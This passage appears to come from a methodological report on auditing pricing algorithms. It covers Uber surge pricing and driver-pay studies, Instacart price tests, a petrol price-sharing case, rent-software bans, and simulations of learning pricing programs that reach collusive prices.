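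The joint-profit model reduced Tesla's total of squared unexplained gains by only 14% to 28%, depending on the provider's share, so many bids still look like mistakes under either model. The match to Tesla is also only "probable" for half of the 14 units listed under it, and is often based on the battery using Tesla hardware.

### The A$5.5 million estimate

Eschenbaum estimates that the withholding cost consumers A$5.5 million a year. For each five-minute interval in the relevant range of shares, Eschenbaum finds the altered bid that would have been best for the battery's owner and multiplies the resulting fall in price by the region's demand. The median fall was A$1.28 per megawatt-hour and the mean was A$2.70. In a region using 6,000 megawatts, the median fall would save 1.28 × 6,000 ÷ 12 = A$640 in five minutes.

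This is a partial-equilibrium estimate: it changes one battery's bid and holds the others fixed. Eschenbaum considers it conservative because ending coordination would change many batteries' bids at once. The study also excludes six days of extreme prices, when withholding may have been especially expensive.

Other simplifications could make the estimate too high. A battery can sell its stored energy only once, but the total adds up savings from many intervals without subtracting the higher prices that might follow when the battery runs low. When several batteries in a region could have changed their bids, the calculation uses the one with the largest effect on the price. Gas and hydroelectric plants might also change their own bids in response to more aggressive battery bids.

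The A$5.5 million also does not measure the software's overall effect on electricity bills. Automated bidding was already widespread when the data began, so the study has no earlier period for comparison. The software may also have saved consumers money by moving cheap solar power into the evening.

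## Audits through test accounts, test shoppers and drivers' records

Few companies publish as much as the Australian electricity market does, so outsiders usually have to gather their own evidence of how a company treats its customers or workers. What they can conclude depends on how much of the situation they control.

Programs that pose as customers give researchers the most control. If researchers recruit real people to make matched requests, they control the requests but usually not each person's account history. Users' own records give researchers no control, but can show what a company charged or paid over several years.

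### Test accounts on Uber in 2015

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, used 43 test accounts to study surge pricing, Uber's practice of multiplying its standard fares when cars were scarce. They wrote a script that imitated the passenger app. Every five seconds, the script sent Uber a location for each account and received the positions of the eight nearest cars, the estimated wait and the surge multiplier. It ran for two weeks in midtown Manhattan and two in downtown San Francisco in April and early May 2015.

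Each copy showed only eight cars, so the researchers had to place the copies close enough together to miss few cars in between. To check the method, they built a simulator that replayed a week of New York taxi trips from 2013, taken from public records, and showed each simulated app only the eight nearest taxis. Their method captured 97% of the taxis and 95% of the occasions when a taxi disappeared from view, usually because a passenger had hired it. They also checked that they weren't causing the surges they measured. When the researchers ran all 43 copies for an hour where nobody would expect a surge, such as in a residential neighbourhood at 4am, the multiplier stayed at 1.

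With this much control, the researchers could work out some of the algorithm's rules. Groups of neighbouring points always had the same multiplier, so Uber must have divided each city into surge areas. Multipliers changed every five minutes and tended to rise when demand came close to the number of available cars. Fares were above the standard rate 14% of the time in Manhattan and 57% of the time in San Francisco. But the researchers' models explained only 37% to 57% of the variation in the next multiplier, which suggests that Uber also used information they couldn't see.

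In April 2015, Chen and colleagues were running 43 Uber accounts when accounts in the same surge area began to receive different multipliers at the same moment. Each difference lasted less than a minute, about 90% affected only one account, and the differing multiplier always matched the one from the previous five minutes. When the researchers sent Uber their logs, its engineers found a bug that gave random customers out-of-date prices, which were usually lower. Without that explanation, an outsider might have suspected Uber of testing how much each person would pay. Identical accounts can thus prove that a company treats customers differently, but the difference may be neither deliberate nor harmful.

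The study also examined whether surges brought out more drivers and discouraged some passengers, as Uber said they were meant to. It compared times when one area's multiplier was at least 0.2 above its neighbours' with times when all areas had the same multiplier. In the surging areas, the share of newly available cars rose by only 3.7% on average. More cars sat idle and fewer disappeared, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that demand had fallen sharply. In five of the six areas studied, more cars left during a surge than at other times.

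These results are less reliable than the findings about the pricing rules because the researchers controlled the accounts but not the surges. Uber raised prices when requests bunched together, and a burst of requests may fade within minutes whatever the price. Disappearing cars are also an imperfect measure of demand, because a car disappears when a passenger books it or when its driver logs off. If high prices persuaded drivers to stay online, fewer cars would have disappeared even if passengers booked as many rides as before. The rise in supply is uncertain too, because some of the "new" cars had just dropped off a passenger.

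All of this describes Uber in 2015, when it kept a fixed 20% of each fare, so a surge raised the driver's pay in proportion to the passenger's price. Uber has since changed its pricing, and in the UK it now sets pay and price separately.

### Requests made at the same moment

Suppose two people look up the same item from the same store at the same moment. The price that person i sees is

pᵢ = m + dᵢ,

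where m is the part that everyone pays at that moment, which depends on things like wholesale costs and demand, and dᵢ is whatever the company adds or subtracts for that person. The difference between the two prices is

p₁ − p₂ = d₁ − d₂.

The common part m cancels out, so auditors don't need to know its value. Unlike a before-and-after comparison or difference-in-differences, this method needs no assumption about trends, because m has no time to change. Researchers use similar logic when they give AI models tasks that differ in a single detail.

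The subtraction also removes any harm that all customers share. If pricing software adds 50 cents to everyone's bill, those 50 cents are part of m, and two matched shoppers will see no difference. Matched requests can therefore detect unequal treatment but not a general rise in prices.

To learn why a company or its workers treat people differently, researchers must also control how the testers differ. *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2021) randomised passengers' names. Testers took nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides on set routes in Boston, each using an account with either an African American-sounding or a white-sounding name, chosen at random. The requests did not have to be simultaneous, because randomisation spreads differences in traffic and time of day evenly between the names.

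Uber drivers saw a passenger's name only after accepting a ride, and they cancelled about twice as often when the name sounded African American, though this did not lead to measurably longer waits. Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, and their cancellations did not depend on it. They may still have discriminated, because a driver who disliked a name could ignore the request, leaving the testers no cancellation to record. An earlier version of the study also covered Seattle, where African American passengers waited up to 35% longer for a ride. In both cities drivers, not the pricing software, treated passengers differently, but the app's design determined when drivers saw a name and therefore how they could discriminate.

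### The Instacart test

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests of prices on Instacart, a US service that sells groceries from other companies' stores. The progressive think tank ran the tests in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In each test, volunteers joined a video call or met in a conference room, added the same 18 to 20 items from one Safeway or Target store to their baskets at the same time, and took screenshots of the prices.

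About 74% of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for those items averaged 13% more than the lowest. Nearly all the shoppers at a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, fell into one of seven groups. Everyone in a group saw the same set of prices, and the groups' totals ranged from $81.24 to $86.78. Ordinary price changes during the test would be unlikely to produce such consistent groups, so the pattern suggests an experiment.

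Instacart confirmed that it ran price tests, but said that it assigned customers at random without using personal data and that most customers saw the standard price. The results are consistent with random assignment, since age, income, race and gender did not significantly predict what a shopper paid. But this is weak evidence that personal data played no role. Only 193 of the 437 participants sent usable data, or about 40 per test, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest difference between groups.

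The participants were also not typical shoppers, because many were members of Consumer Reports. This does not affect the main finding that they saw different prices for the same item at the same moment.

The tests' cost to shoppers is less clear. Groundwork Collaborative estimates that they could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries. The 7% appears to be the average gap between the highest and lowest basket prices. A family would therefore lose $1,200 only if it always saw the highest prices and would otherwise have paid the lowest.

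The average loss would be smaller. At a Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, $84.43 and $84.81. Another 21% saw $87.91, and 13% saw $90.47. The average was about $86.10, or 2% above the lowest total. That difference would come to about $340 a year. The same calculation would give a larger figure for the Safeway in Seattle, where 92% of shoppers saw a total above the lowest one.

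The lowest price may also be the wrong benchmark. For a box of crackers in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw $4.89 and the rest saw less, down to $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, as Instacart's reply suggests, the experiment gave 38% of shoppers a discount. If the standard price was $3.99, it overcharged 92% of them. Screenshots don't show which price was standard, only how the prices differed from each other.

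The tests could cost shoppers more later if retailers used the results to set a higher price for everyone. A matched test would then find no difference between shoppers. Instacart advertised that its pricing software could raise stores' sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart announced the end of the programme on 22 December.

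### Drivers' records before and after dynamic pricing

Matched requests capture a single moment, so they can't show how a driver's earnings changed over a year. Chen and colleagues also couldn't use test accounts on the driver's side, because Uber required drivers to sign a document that prohibited collecting data from their app.

Auditors can also use records that drivers request under data protection law, which gives people in the UK and the EU a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes these requests on drivers' behalf. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by their timestamps. The resulting dataset covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258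 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. For much of that period the records included the passenger's fare, which Uber no longer showed drivers in their weekly earnings reports.

The study compares the years before and after February 2023, when Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. Uber completed the UK rollout by that summer. Fares originally depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed percentage that eventually reached 25%. Under dynamic pricing, Uber calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The table shows average inflation-adjusted hourly pay before costs such as fuel and insurance.

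| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour on the app, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour spent collecting or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of time drivers spent on a job, which fell from about 60% to 53% after the change. Drivers earned almost as much as before for each hour on a job, but they spent more of their time waiting without pay. By this rough calculation, the extra waiting accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay. In most months since 2023, drivers in the study spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

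Some drivers did much worse than others. Of the 114 who had records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before it. Those who did better tended to accept more of the trips Uber offered, but the difference was small.

The average for these 114 drivers fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger fall than the one across all drivers, but the printed figures show a 14% fall across all drivers. They may have adjusted only the figures for all drivers for inflation. If they adjusted both, some of the 14% fall may reflect a change in which drivers the data covered, since the 8% comes from following the same people.

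### Did dynamic pricing cause the fall in pay?

Uber moved all its UK drivers to dynamic pricing within a few months, so the study compares pay and waiting time before and after the change, without a control group. Binns and colleagues accept that this cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on either. Pay would also have fallen if 2022 was an unusually good year for drivers, for example because passengers returned after the pandemic faster than drivers did.

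Growth in the number of drivers is a particularly plausible alternative explanation for the longer waits. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had been recruiting heavily, and one mentioned 10,000 new drivers. If more drivers share the same number of trips, they wait longer whatever the pricing formula. Dynamic pricing may also have lengthened waits, for instance if higher fares discouraged passengers, but the records aren't enough to separate these causes.

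The rollout might have allowed a better comparison, with drivers in cities that got dynamic pricing later serving as a control group for a few months. But Uber has not announced when each region changed over, and most of the drivers in the study worked in London.

Volunteer selection could bias the results in either direction. The 258 drivers, out of Uber's roughly 100,000 in the UK, all chose to sign up with an organisation that campaigns for gig workers. The study used data that Uber supplied from October 2023 onwards, after the change, so the drivers who had lost most may have had the strongest reason to take part, which would exaggerate the fall. But drivers who had lost so much that they quit may be missing, which would make the fall look smaller. The sample had a similar mix of men and women to the wider workforce and was slightly younger, but this doesn't show whether its drivers'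 pay changed by a typical amount.

The study also reports that pay became harder to predict, which matters to drivers who rely on experience to choose where and when to work. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average, but a model trained on trips from 2017 explained 79% of the variation in 2023 pay. If dynamic pricing had made old patterns useless, the older model should have failed too. Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022, which may have made that year's data a poor basis for predicting later pay.

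### Uber's share of the fare

The evidence that dynamic pricing changed how Uber divides fares is stronger. Changes in demand cannot make a fixed 25% commission vary from trip to trip. Under dynamic pricing, Uber's median share was 29%, but Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others.

When the press reported that Uber's share of a fare could reach 47%, a spokesman said such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues found that the mean share was still 25%. But Uber can keep more money without raising its average percentage. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £30. At a flat 25%, Uber keeps £10 of the £40. If it takes 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £30 fare, the average percentage is still 25%, but Uber keeps £1 + £12 = £13.

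The records show this pattern, with Uber taking a higher percentage of the fare on more expensive trips. After paying the driver, it kept an average of £11.70 for each hour that a driver was on a trip, 38% more than the earlier £8.47. Dynamic pricing may not account for the whole increase. The £8.47 figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and the records lack usable fares for the following year, so some of the increase may have come before dynamic pricing began. Some may also reflect general inflation.

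Uber's share also depends on how one counts passenger promotions. Uber subtracts them, along with certain fees, when it calculates the weekly average it now shows drivers. Binns and colleagues leave promotions in because Uber chose to offer them.

### Estimates from Uber's internal data

Drivers' records don't cover people who opened the app, saw the price and decided not to ride. Uber has this information, and *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) used it to estimate how much riders gained from UberX, Uber's standard service. The paper draws on nearly 50 million sessions from the first 24 weeks of 2015 in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco. Two of its five authors worked at Uber.

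Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that people would have paid and what they did pay. Simply comparing orders at high and low prices would give a misleading estimate, because surges tend to happen when many people badly want a ride. The study instead used the way Uber's app rounded the exact multiplier calculated by its algorithm, so that 1.249 became 1.2 and 1.251 became 1.3. Conditions on either side of the threshold were nearly identical, but one group of riders saw a price about 8% higher. The difference in how often the two groups ordered, adjusted for differences in waiting time, shows how much the price affected demand. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

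Suppose that of 1,000 people who open the app, 700 order a ride at $10 and 630 would order at $11. At a $10 fare, each of those 630 riders gains at least $1, because they would have paid $11. Repeating the comparison at each threshold shows how many riders would have paid still more, and adding up their gains gives the total surplus.

Most of the estimates implied that a 10% higher price reduced orders by only 4% to 6%, so many riders would have paid a lot more than they did. The estimated total benefit to riders in the four cities was $2.9 billion for 2015, or about $1.60 for every dollar they spent. This response to price looks weaker than the large fall in demand that Chen and colleagues inferred from disappearing cars. The difference may be partly because some riders waited out a surge and ordered a few minutes later. Chen and colleagues would have recorded lower demand in that five-minute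 interval, while Uber's records could still count the session as ending in an order.

The $2.9 billion is the value of having UberX available, not the benefit of surge pricing. It measures what riders would lose if UberX disappeared briefly and its competitors stayed the same. If UberX were gone for longer, taxi companies could expand and some riders could buy cars, so riders would probably lose less.

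Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, estimated the effect of surge pricing itself. He used Uber's data to build a model of riders and drivers, then compared surge pricing with a uniform price level set by Uber. He reported the results as percentages of Uber's gross revenue.

| | Effect of surge pricing |
|---|---|
| Riders' surplus | +3.57% |
| Drivers' surplus | −0.98% |
| Uber's current profit | −0.50% |

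Riders at every income level gained. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, probably because they can't choose to drive only when prices are high. South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* describes a similar split in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, where surge pricing helped part-time drivers who picked the best hours but reduced full-time drivers' earnings. Castillo's figures depend on how well his model predicts what people would do under a uniform price.

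Internal data cover far more people than an outside audit can, but the company decides who may use them. Cohen and colleagues chose their sample together with Uber, partly to avoid revealing sensitive business information. Uber also gave Nosko data for *Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, which examines an outage of the surge system. Relying on such access makes results harder to check, though it doesn't make them wrong. A company also has little reason to share data for a study likely to embarrass it. Castillo published his code with a synthetic dataset in place of some of the confidential records, so other researchers can run his calculations but can't fully reproduce his results without Uber's permission.

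### How riders can gain while drivers lose

A single change can help riders and reduce drivers' hourly pay. Suppose passengers in a city take 300 rides an hour and drivers receive £10 for each. With 150 drivers on the app, each completes two rides and earns £20 an hour. If 50 more drivers join and demand stays the same, each completes 1.5 rides and earns £15. Riders wait less because more free cars are nearby. Uber's costs hardly change because it pays by the trip, so drivers bear the cost of their extra waiting between rides.

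Drivers as a group still receive £3,000 an hour, and the 50 who joined may prefer £15 to what they could earn elsewhere. The 150 who were already there are worse off. An estimate of the average benefit to riders would not include these drivers' loss, because it is based only on what riders pay and what they would have been willing to pay.

Setting the $2.9 billion against the fall in UK drivers' pay would also be a mistake, because the $2.9 billion is for American riders in 2015, while the fall in UK pay came after a new pricing system replaced the old one. Binns and colleagues report that passengers paid more under the new system, so British riders may not have gained from the change.

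Changes in the number of drivers could also explain why a new fare or commission has little lasting effect on hourly pay. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) found that after Uber raised its fares, drivers' hourly earnings returned to roughly their old level within about two months, mainly because drivers spent a smaller share of their time carrying passengers. Riders waited less but were probably worse off overall because of the higher fares.

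If the same adjustment happens in the UK, a change in Uber's share should affect hourly pay only for a few months, and a longer fall would need another cause, such as more people looking for driving work. However, two of the three authors worked at Uber, and the study covered changes to a standard fare, not a system that sets fares and pay separately. To find out whether drivers' pay adjusts the same way under dynamic pricing, researchers would need the date each UK city switched and the number of drivers on the app before and after.

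## Bans, outages and withdrawals as natural experiments

Uber chose when to introduce dynamic pricing, and landlords and filling stations chose when to buy their pricing software. Those choices may have depended on how pay, rents or margins were already changing. Studying the removal of a system can avoid this problem. If a fault or a court order switches off the pricing software at every apartment building in a city, both well-managed and badly managed buildings lose it. Each building has the same owner, staff and location before and after the shutdown, so the owners' reasons for adopting the software cannot explain a sudden change in rents.

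A ban, outage or withdrawal works as a natural experiment only if firms actually stop using the system or the data it depends on. Its timing must also be unrelated to where prices were heading, so a ban that a city passed because rents were soaring doesn't qualify. The comparison firms must carry on as before.

Even a clean removal may not reverse the effect of adoption. Owners who learned from the software that undercutting a neighbour is unprofitable may keep their prices high without it. The software may therefore have raised prices even if they stay the same after its removal.

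### An outage of surge pricing

At 1.24am on New Year's Day 2015, one of Uber's busiest nights of the year, a technical fault switched off its surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes. Fares around Madison Square Garden fell from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, 2015) found that during the outage a much smaller share of requests ended in a ride and expected waits rose sharply. Hall and Kendrick worked at Uber. Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, took no payment but relied on the company's data.

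The paper contrasts the outage with the end of a sold-out concert at the same venue that March, when surge pricing was working. Up to four times as many people as usual opened the app, and up to twice as many drivers were active nearby. The share of requests that ended in a ride did not change, and passengers waited 2.6 minutes on average. The paper acknowledges that some drivers may have come because they knew the concert was ending, not because of the surge. The outage is better evidence, since demand was high both before and during it.

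The completion rate can fall even when the number of rides stays the same. Suppose there are 100 free cars. At 2.7 times the standard fare, 100 people request a ride and all get one. At the standard fare, 400 people request a ride and only 100 get one. The completion rate falls from 100% to 25%, although the number of rides is the same and passengers pay less. Rides do go to whoever asks first instead of those who need one most, which is a loss. There would be a further loss if drivers went home. The paper suggests that they probably did, but the fault also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working.

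If the fault damaged those records, it may also have disrupted the matching of passengers with drivers, which would have lowered the completion rate whatever the fare. The authors call the cause of the fault "seemingly random", but heavy traffic can make software fail. If it did so here, the outage began just as demand was becoming exceptional. Data from other cities on the same night would help separate the effect of the outage from that of the usual rush after midnight.

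The outage also can't show what would happen if Uber abolished surge pricing, because drivers had gone out that night expecting high fares. Without surge pricing, fewer drivers might work on New Year's Eve, or Uber might raise its standard fare to attract them.

### When Coles left a price-sharing platform

An Australian antitrust case led to a longer removal, this time of data. The country's five largest fuel retailers used to send their stations' prices to the company Informed Sources every 15 or 30 minutes, and in return could see each other's prices, which motorists could not. In 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission alleged that this arrangement reduced competition in Melbourne. Under a settlement in December 2015, Coles, one of the five, agreed to leave the platform in April 2016. The commission expected prices to become more competitive.

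*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023), a draft of a study published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, found that petrol margins in Melbourne rose after Coles left a price-sharing platform. They rose by 5.9 cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at the other four retailers, or roughly 50%. The study used daily station prices from May 2015 to December 2017. Melbourne petrol prices move in cycles, jumping by ten cents or more and then falling until margins are close to zero, so the study compared margins at the same point in the cycle before and after Coles left.

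| Margin in cents per litre | Coles before | Coles after | Others before | Others after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a price jump | 24 | 27 | 21 | 24 |
| End of the cycle | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 1.8 |

The proposed explanation is that Coles could no longer react quickly to its rivals, which made it safer for everyone to charge more. In a simple example from the model, two stations each earn 8 cents a litre when they set prices at the same moment. If one has to set its price first and can't change it, its most profitable margin is 12 cents, because its rival will respond by raising its own margin to 10. That station's market share drops from 50% to 37.5%, but its profit rises by an eighth and its rival's profit rises by more than half.

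Several results fit this account. Coles began changing its prices much less often, while its rivals changed theirs about as often as before. In surveys of fewer than 200 Melbourne motorists each, the share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44% in 2015 to 30% in 2017.

However, the study is a before-and-after comparison. Sydney could not serve as a control because Coles left the platform nationwide and Sydney prices changed in a similar way. The paper argues that nothing else important changed, since there were no mergers and oil prices were fairly stable. But Coles's prices had already separated from its rivals' in March 2016, weeks before it stopped sending data on 15 April. Coles may have lost access to its rivals' prices before it stopped supplying its own, as the paper suggests, or it may have decided to pursue higher margins for other reasons. The estimates exclude March and April,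 but this does not settle which explanation is right.

The removal was also only partial, because as soon as Coles left, Informed Sources sent drivers to record Coles's prices, at 75 stations a day and later at 98. Rivals could still follow most of Coles's prices, while Coles probably knew much less about theirs. The study estimates the effect of that imbalance rather than the effect of closing the platform.

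UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a separate seven-year study of Melbourne, also presented by Byrne. It found that retailers had used the platform to coordinate and had raised margins by about 30%. Margins could have risen when everyone shared data and risen again when one retailer stopped, so the later rise does not mean that the platform had been good for motorists. *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, a follow-up paper by Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), warns that removing a single participant may not end coordination. Two of the Coles study's five authors had worked for the commission on the case, and a third for the retailer 7-Eleven.

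### What the rental rules forbid

In rental housing, the removals come from new laws and a legal settlement. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists 14 local ordinances, starting with San Francisco's. Most target software that uses competitors' nonpublic data, such as the rents tenants actually pay, and few ban pricing software outright. The table shows the main differences.

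| Rule | In force | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 | Selling or using software that advises on rents or occupancy by analysing competitors' nonpublic data |
| Philadelphia | February 2025 | Software that helps landlords coordinate by collecting nonpublic data on rents, supply and occupancy and recommending rents |
| San Diego | June 2025 | Much the same as San Francisco; public data remain allowed |
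| Seattle | July 2025 | Specified services that coordinate rents between landlords |
| New York State | 15 December 2025 | Setting rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels on the recommendation of software that combines data from two or more landlords |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends |

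California's law allows a landlord to use rent-setting software without any agreement or coercion. It is therefore narrower than Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent-Setting Software* (2025) suggests in describing New York and California as the first states to ban the use of such software for setting rents. The law is also broader than the city ordinances in some ways. It covers all industries, so the drivers suing Kalibrate can rely on it, and a practitioner quoted in GlobeSt's *Decoding San Diego's New Apartment Rent Algorithm Ordinance* (2025) reads it as covering public data too.

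RealPage's settlement with the US Justice Department applies nationwide and leaves the software on sale. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed on 24 November 2025, gives the company 180 days from a related court order to make most of the changes:

- The software may not use other owners' nonpublic data when it calculates a building's rent. There is a narrow exception for buildings with less than two years of data of their own, which may borrow from a building in another metropolitan area.
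- RealPage may train its models on other owners' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. The models may not pick up geographic differences finer than those between states.
- Any limit on how far a recommended rent can move in a day must be the same for increases and decreases.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

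The software can still use advertised rents and other public information. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and accepted a court-appointed monitor.

### A faulty inference from rising rents

No one has published a credible estimate of how any of these bans has affected rents. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) reviews the evidence on rent-setting software and cites studies of its adoption and of RealPage's 2017 purchase of LRO, but no study of a ban.

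Commentators have drawn conclusions anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (June 2026) attributes rising prices to the bans in its title. It pointed out that median asking rents had risen in a year by 7.3% in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco, both of which had banned algorithmic rent-setting.

The article mentions a more likely cause, a shortage of more than 400,000 homes in the New York area. A shortage pushes up rents, and high rents make politicians more likely to ban the software. Suppose that, without a ban, rents would rise by 8% a year in cities with a shortage and 3% elsewhere. The cities with a shortage ban the software, which lowers their increase to 7%. Anyone who compares the two groups will find that rents rose 4 percentage points faster in the cities with bans and may conclude that the bans did harm, although they slowed the increase.

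The dates don't support the argument either. New York's ban had been in force for only about half of the year. San Francisco's had been in force for all of it, so the 16.9% figure covers no period before the ban and can't show whether rents rose faster once it began. The argument also relies on two cities with large increases and leaves out others, such as Philadelphia and Seattle. A defender of the bans could make the same mistake by choosing cities where rents had fallen.

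### A better test

A better test would compare buildings that used the software with similar buildings that didn't, both in cities with bans and in matched cities without them. The matched cities should have had similar rent growth, vacancy rates, construction and software use before the ban. This invented example shows the change in rents in the year after the ban.

| | City with a ban | Matched cities |
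|---|---|---|
| Buildings that had used the software | +6.0% | +5.0% |
| Other buildings | +6.5% | +4.5% |
| Difference | −0.5 points | +0.5 points |

The triple-differences estimate of the ban's effect is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0 percentage point. Comparing only the buildings that had used the software would give +1.0, because rents were rising faster in the city with the ban. Triple differences removes the effect of a housing shortage if the shortage raises rents equally at both kinds of building. It assumes that without the ban, the gap between the two kinds of building would have changed by the same amount in every city.

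Researchers would need to classify buildings by their use of the software before anyone proposed the ban. Otherwise a landlord who stopped using it before the ban took effect would count as a non-user. Calder-Wang and Kim's panel has the right kind of data but ends in 2019. An updated version should record rents on new leases every month, since a change in recommended rents can take a year to reach all tenants.

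The bans may have only a small effect on rents. Calder-Wang and Kim put the markup from coordination at about 1.4% of rent, and several of the bans allow software that uses only public data. If the test gave an estimate of zero with a standard error of 1 percentage point, a ban could still have lowered rents by 1.4% or raised them by as much. Researchers would need to combine several cities rather than add more buildings in the same city, because events such as the opening of a large employer can affect many buildings there at once.

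The test should also measure occupancy and cover good and bad years. If the software mainly helps landlords adjust rents faster, a ban could lower rents in a boom and raise them in a recession. Doane and colleagues argue that the settlement could weaken competition, because it removes the current local data that landlords would need to cut rents when their rivals have vacancies.

If non-users lowered their rents to follow software users, the estimate would miss part of the ban's effect, just as the studies of adoption would if non-users followed rents up. Comparing non-users in the city with the ban to non-users in the matched cities could reveal this, but the result would depend heavily on how well the cities match.

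### Evasion, anticipation and court challenges

Landlords may ignore a ban. Tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia have sued landlords for allegedly using prohibited software, according to Morgan Lewis. If stopping use of the software lowers rents by 1 point but only 40% of the buildings stop, the average effect is 0.4 points. Researchers can recover the full effect by dividing the average by the share that stopped, but if they rely on landlords' statements and those put the share at 80%, they would get only 0.5 points. Minneapolis requires owners to declare that they don't use such software, according to the Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight's *RESJ Impact Statement* (2026), but researchers should check these declarations against vendors' records.

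Vendors can also comply by changing the data their software uses, so a building may keep its subscription but lose the part that the ban targets. If vendors make the same change everywhere, the matched cities lose it too. If a ban lowers rents by 1 point, but the settlement has already lowered them by 0.7 points in the matched cities, the test would find an effect of only 0.3 points. The period after the settlement is therefore much less useful than the months before it. Product changes may have affected those earlier months too, because a lawyer for RealPage referred to its "prior and planned product changes" when it settled. Private lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords may also have changed landlords' behaviour across the country. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that these lawsuits ended in settlements of nearly $360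 million.

People can react to a ban before it takes effect, which makes the "before" period unreliable. San Francisco's supervisors voted for the ban months before it took effect, and landlords may have dropped the software early or raised rents while they still could. The baseline should end before the proposal became public, and researchers should leave out the months between then and the start of the ban, as Byrne and colleagues did with March and April 2016.

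Court challenges make it harder to say when a ban was in force. RealPage sued New York in November 2025, arguing that the law violates its free speech rights. By the end of September 2026, a federal judge had granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the company was "marginally" likely to succeed on that claim (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The injunction stops the state's attorney general from enforcing part of the law, and the state has asked the judge to reconsider. Some landlords may have expected the injunction and never stopped using the software, which would make the ban look ineffective.

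An injunction can also help researchers, because its timing depends more on legal arguments and court schedules than on rents. If rents at buildings that had used the software fell relative to others after the ban and rose again once landlords could return to it, a difference in long-term trends would be unlikely to explain the pattern. In New York, researchers would first have to find out how many landlords stopped in December 2025 and how many have since started again.

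## Simulated markets and tests of the algorithm itself

If rents fell after a ban on the software and rose again after an injunction blocked the ban, researchers would know that the software had raised rents, but not how. It might have coordinated landlords or just reacted faster to a strong market. Simulations can help identify the mechanism because researchers who build a market know its competitive price and can force one seller to cut its price and watch how the others respond.

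### Two programs that learn to set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. In each period, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. The programs stored only the previous period's prices and had no information about demand, no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate.

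The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program had a score, Q, for every price it could charge after every pair of previous prices, which makes 15 × 225 = 3,375 scores. A score estimates all the future profit that follows from charging that price. After each period, the program updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this period + δ × best Q in the new situation).

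The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the score, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charged the price with the highest score but sometimes tried one at random, and it did so less often over time.

In an invented case with δ = 0.95, two sellers charge a high price and earn 5 each per period, which is worth 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 if it continues. Undercutting earns 8 once. If the rival doesn't react, undercutting is worth 8 + 0.95 × 100 = 103, so the program learns to undercut. If the rival retaliates and the best score in the next period drops to 94, undercutting is worth only 8 + 0.95 × 94 = 97.3, and the program learns to keep its price up. With α = 0.15, one retaliation lowers the score for undercutting only from 103 to 102.1, which is one reason this kind of learning takes so long.

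Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The average gain was 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the most closely studied setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

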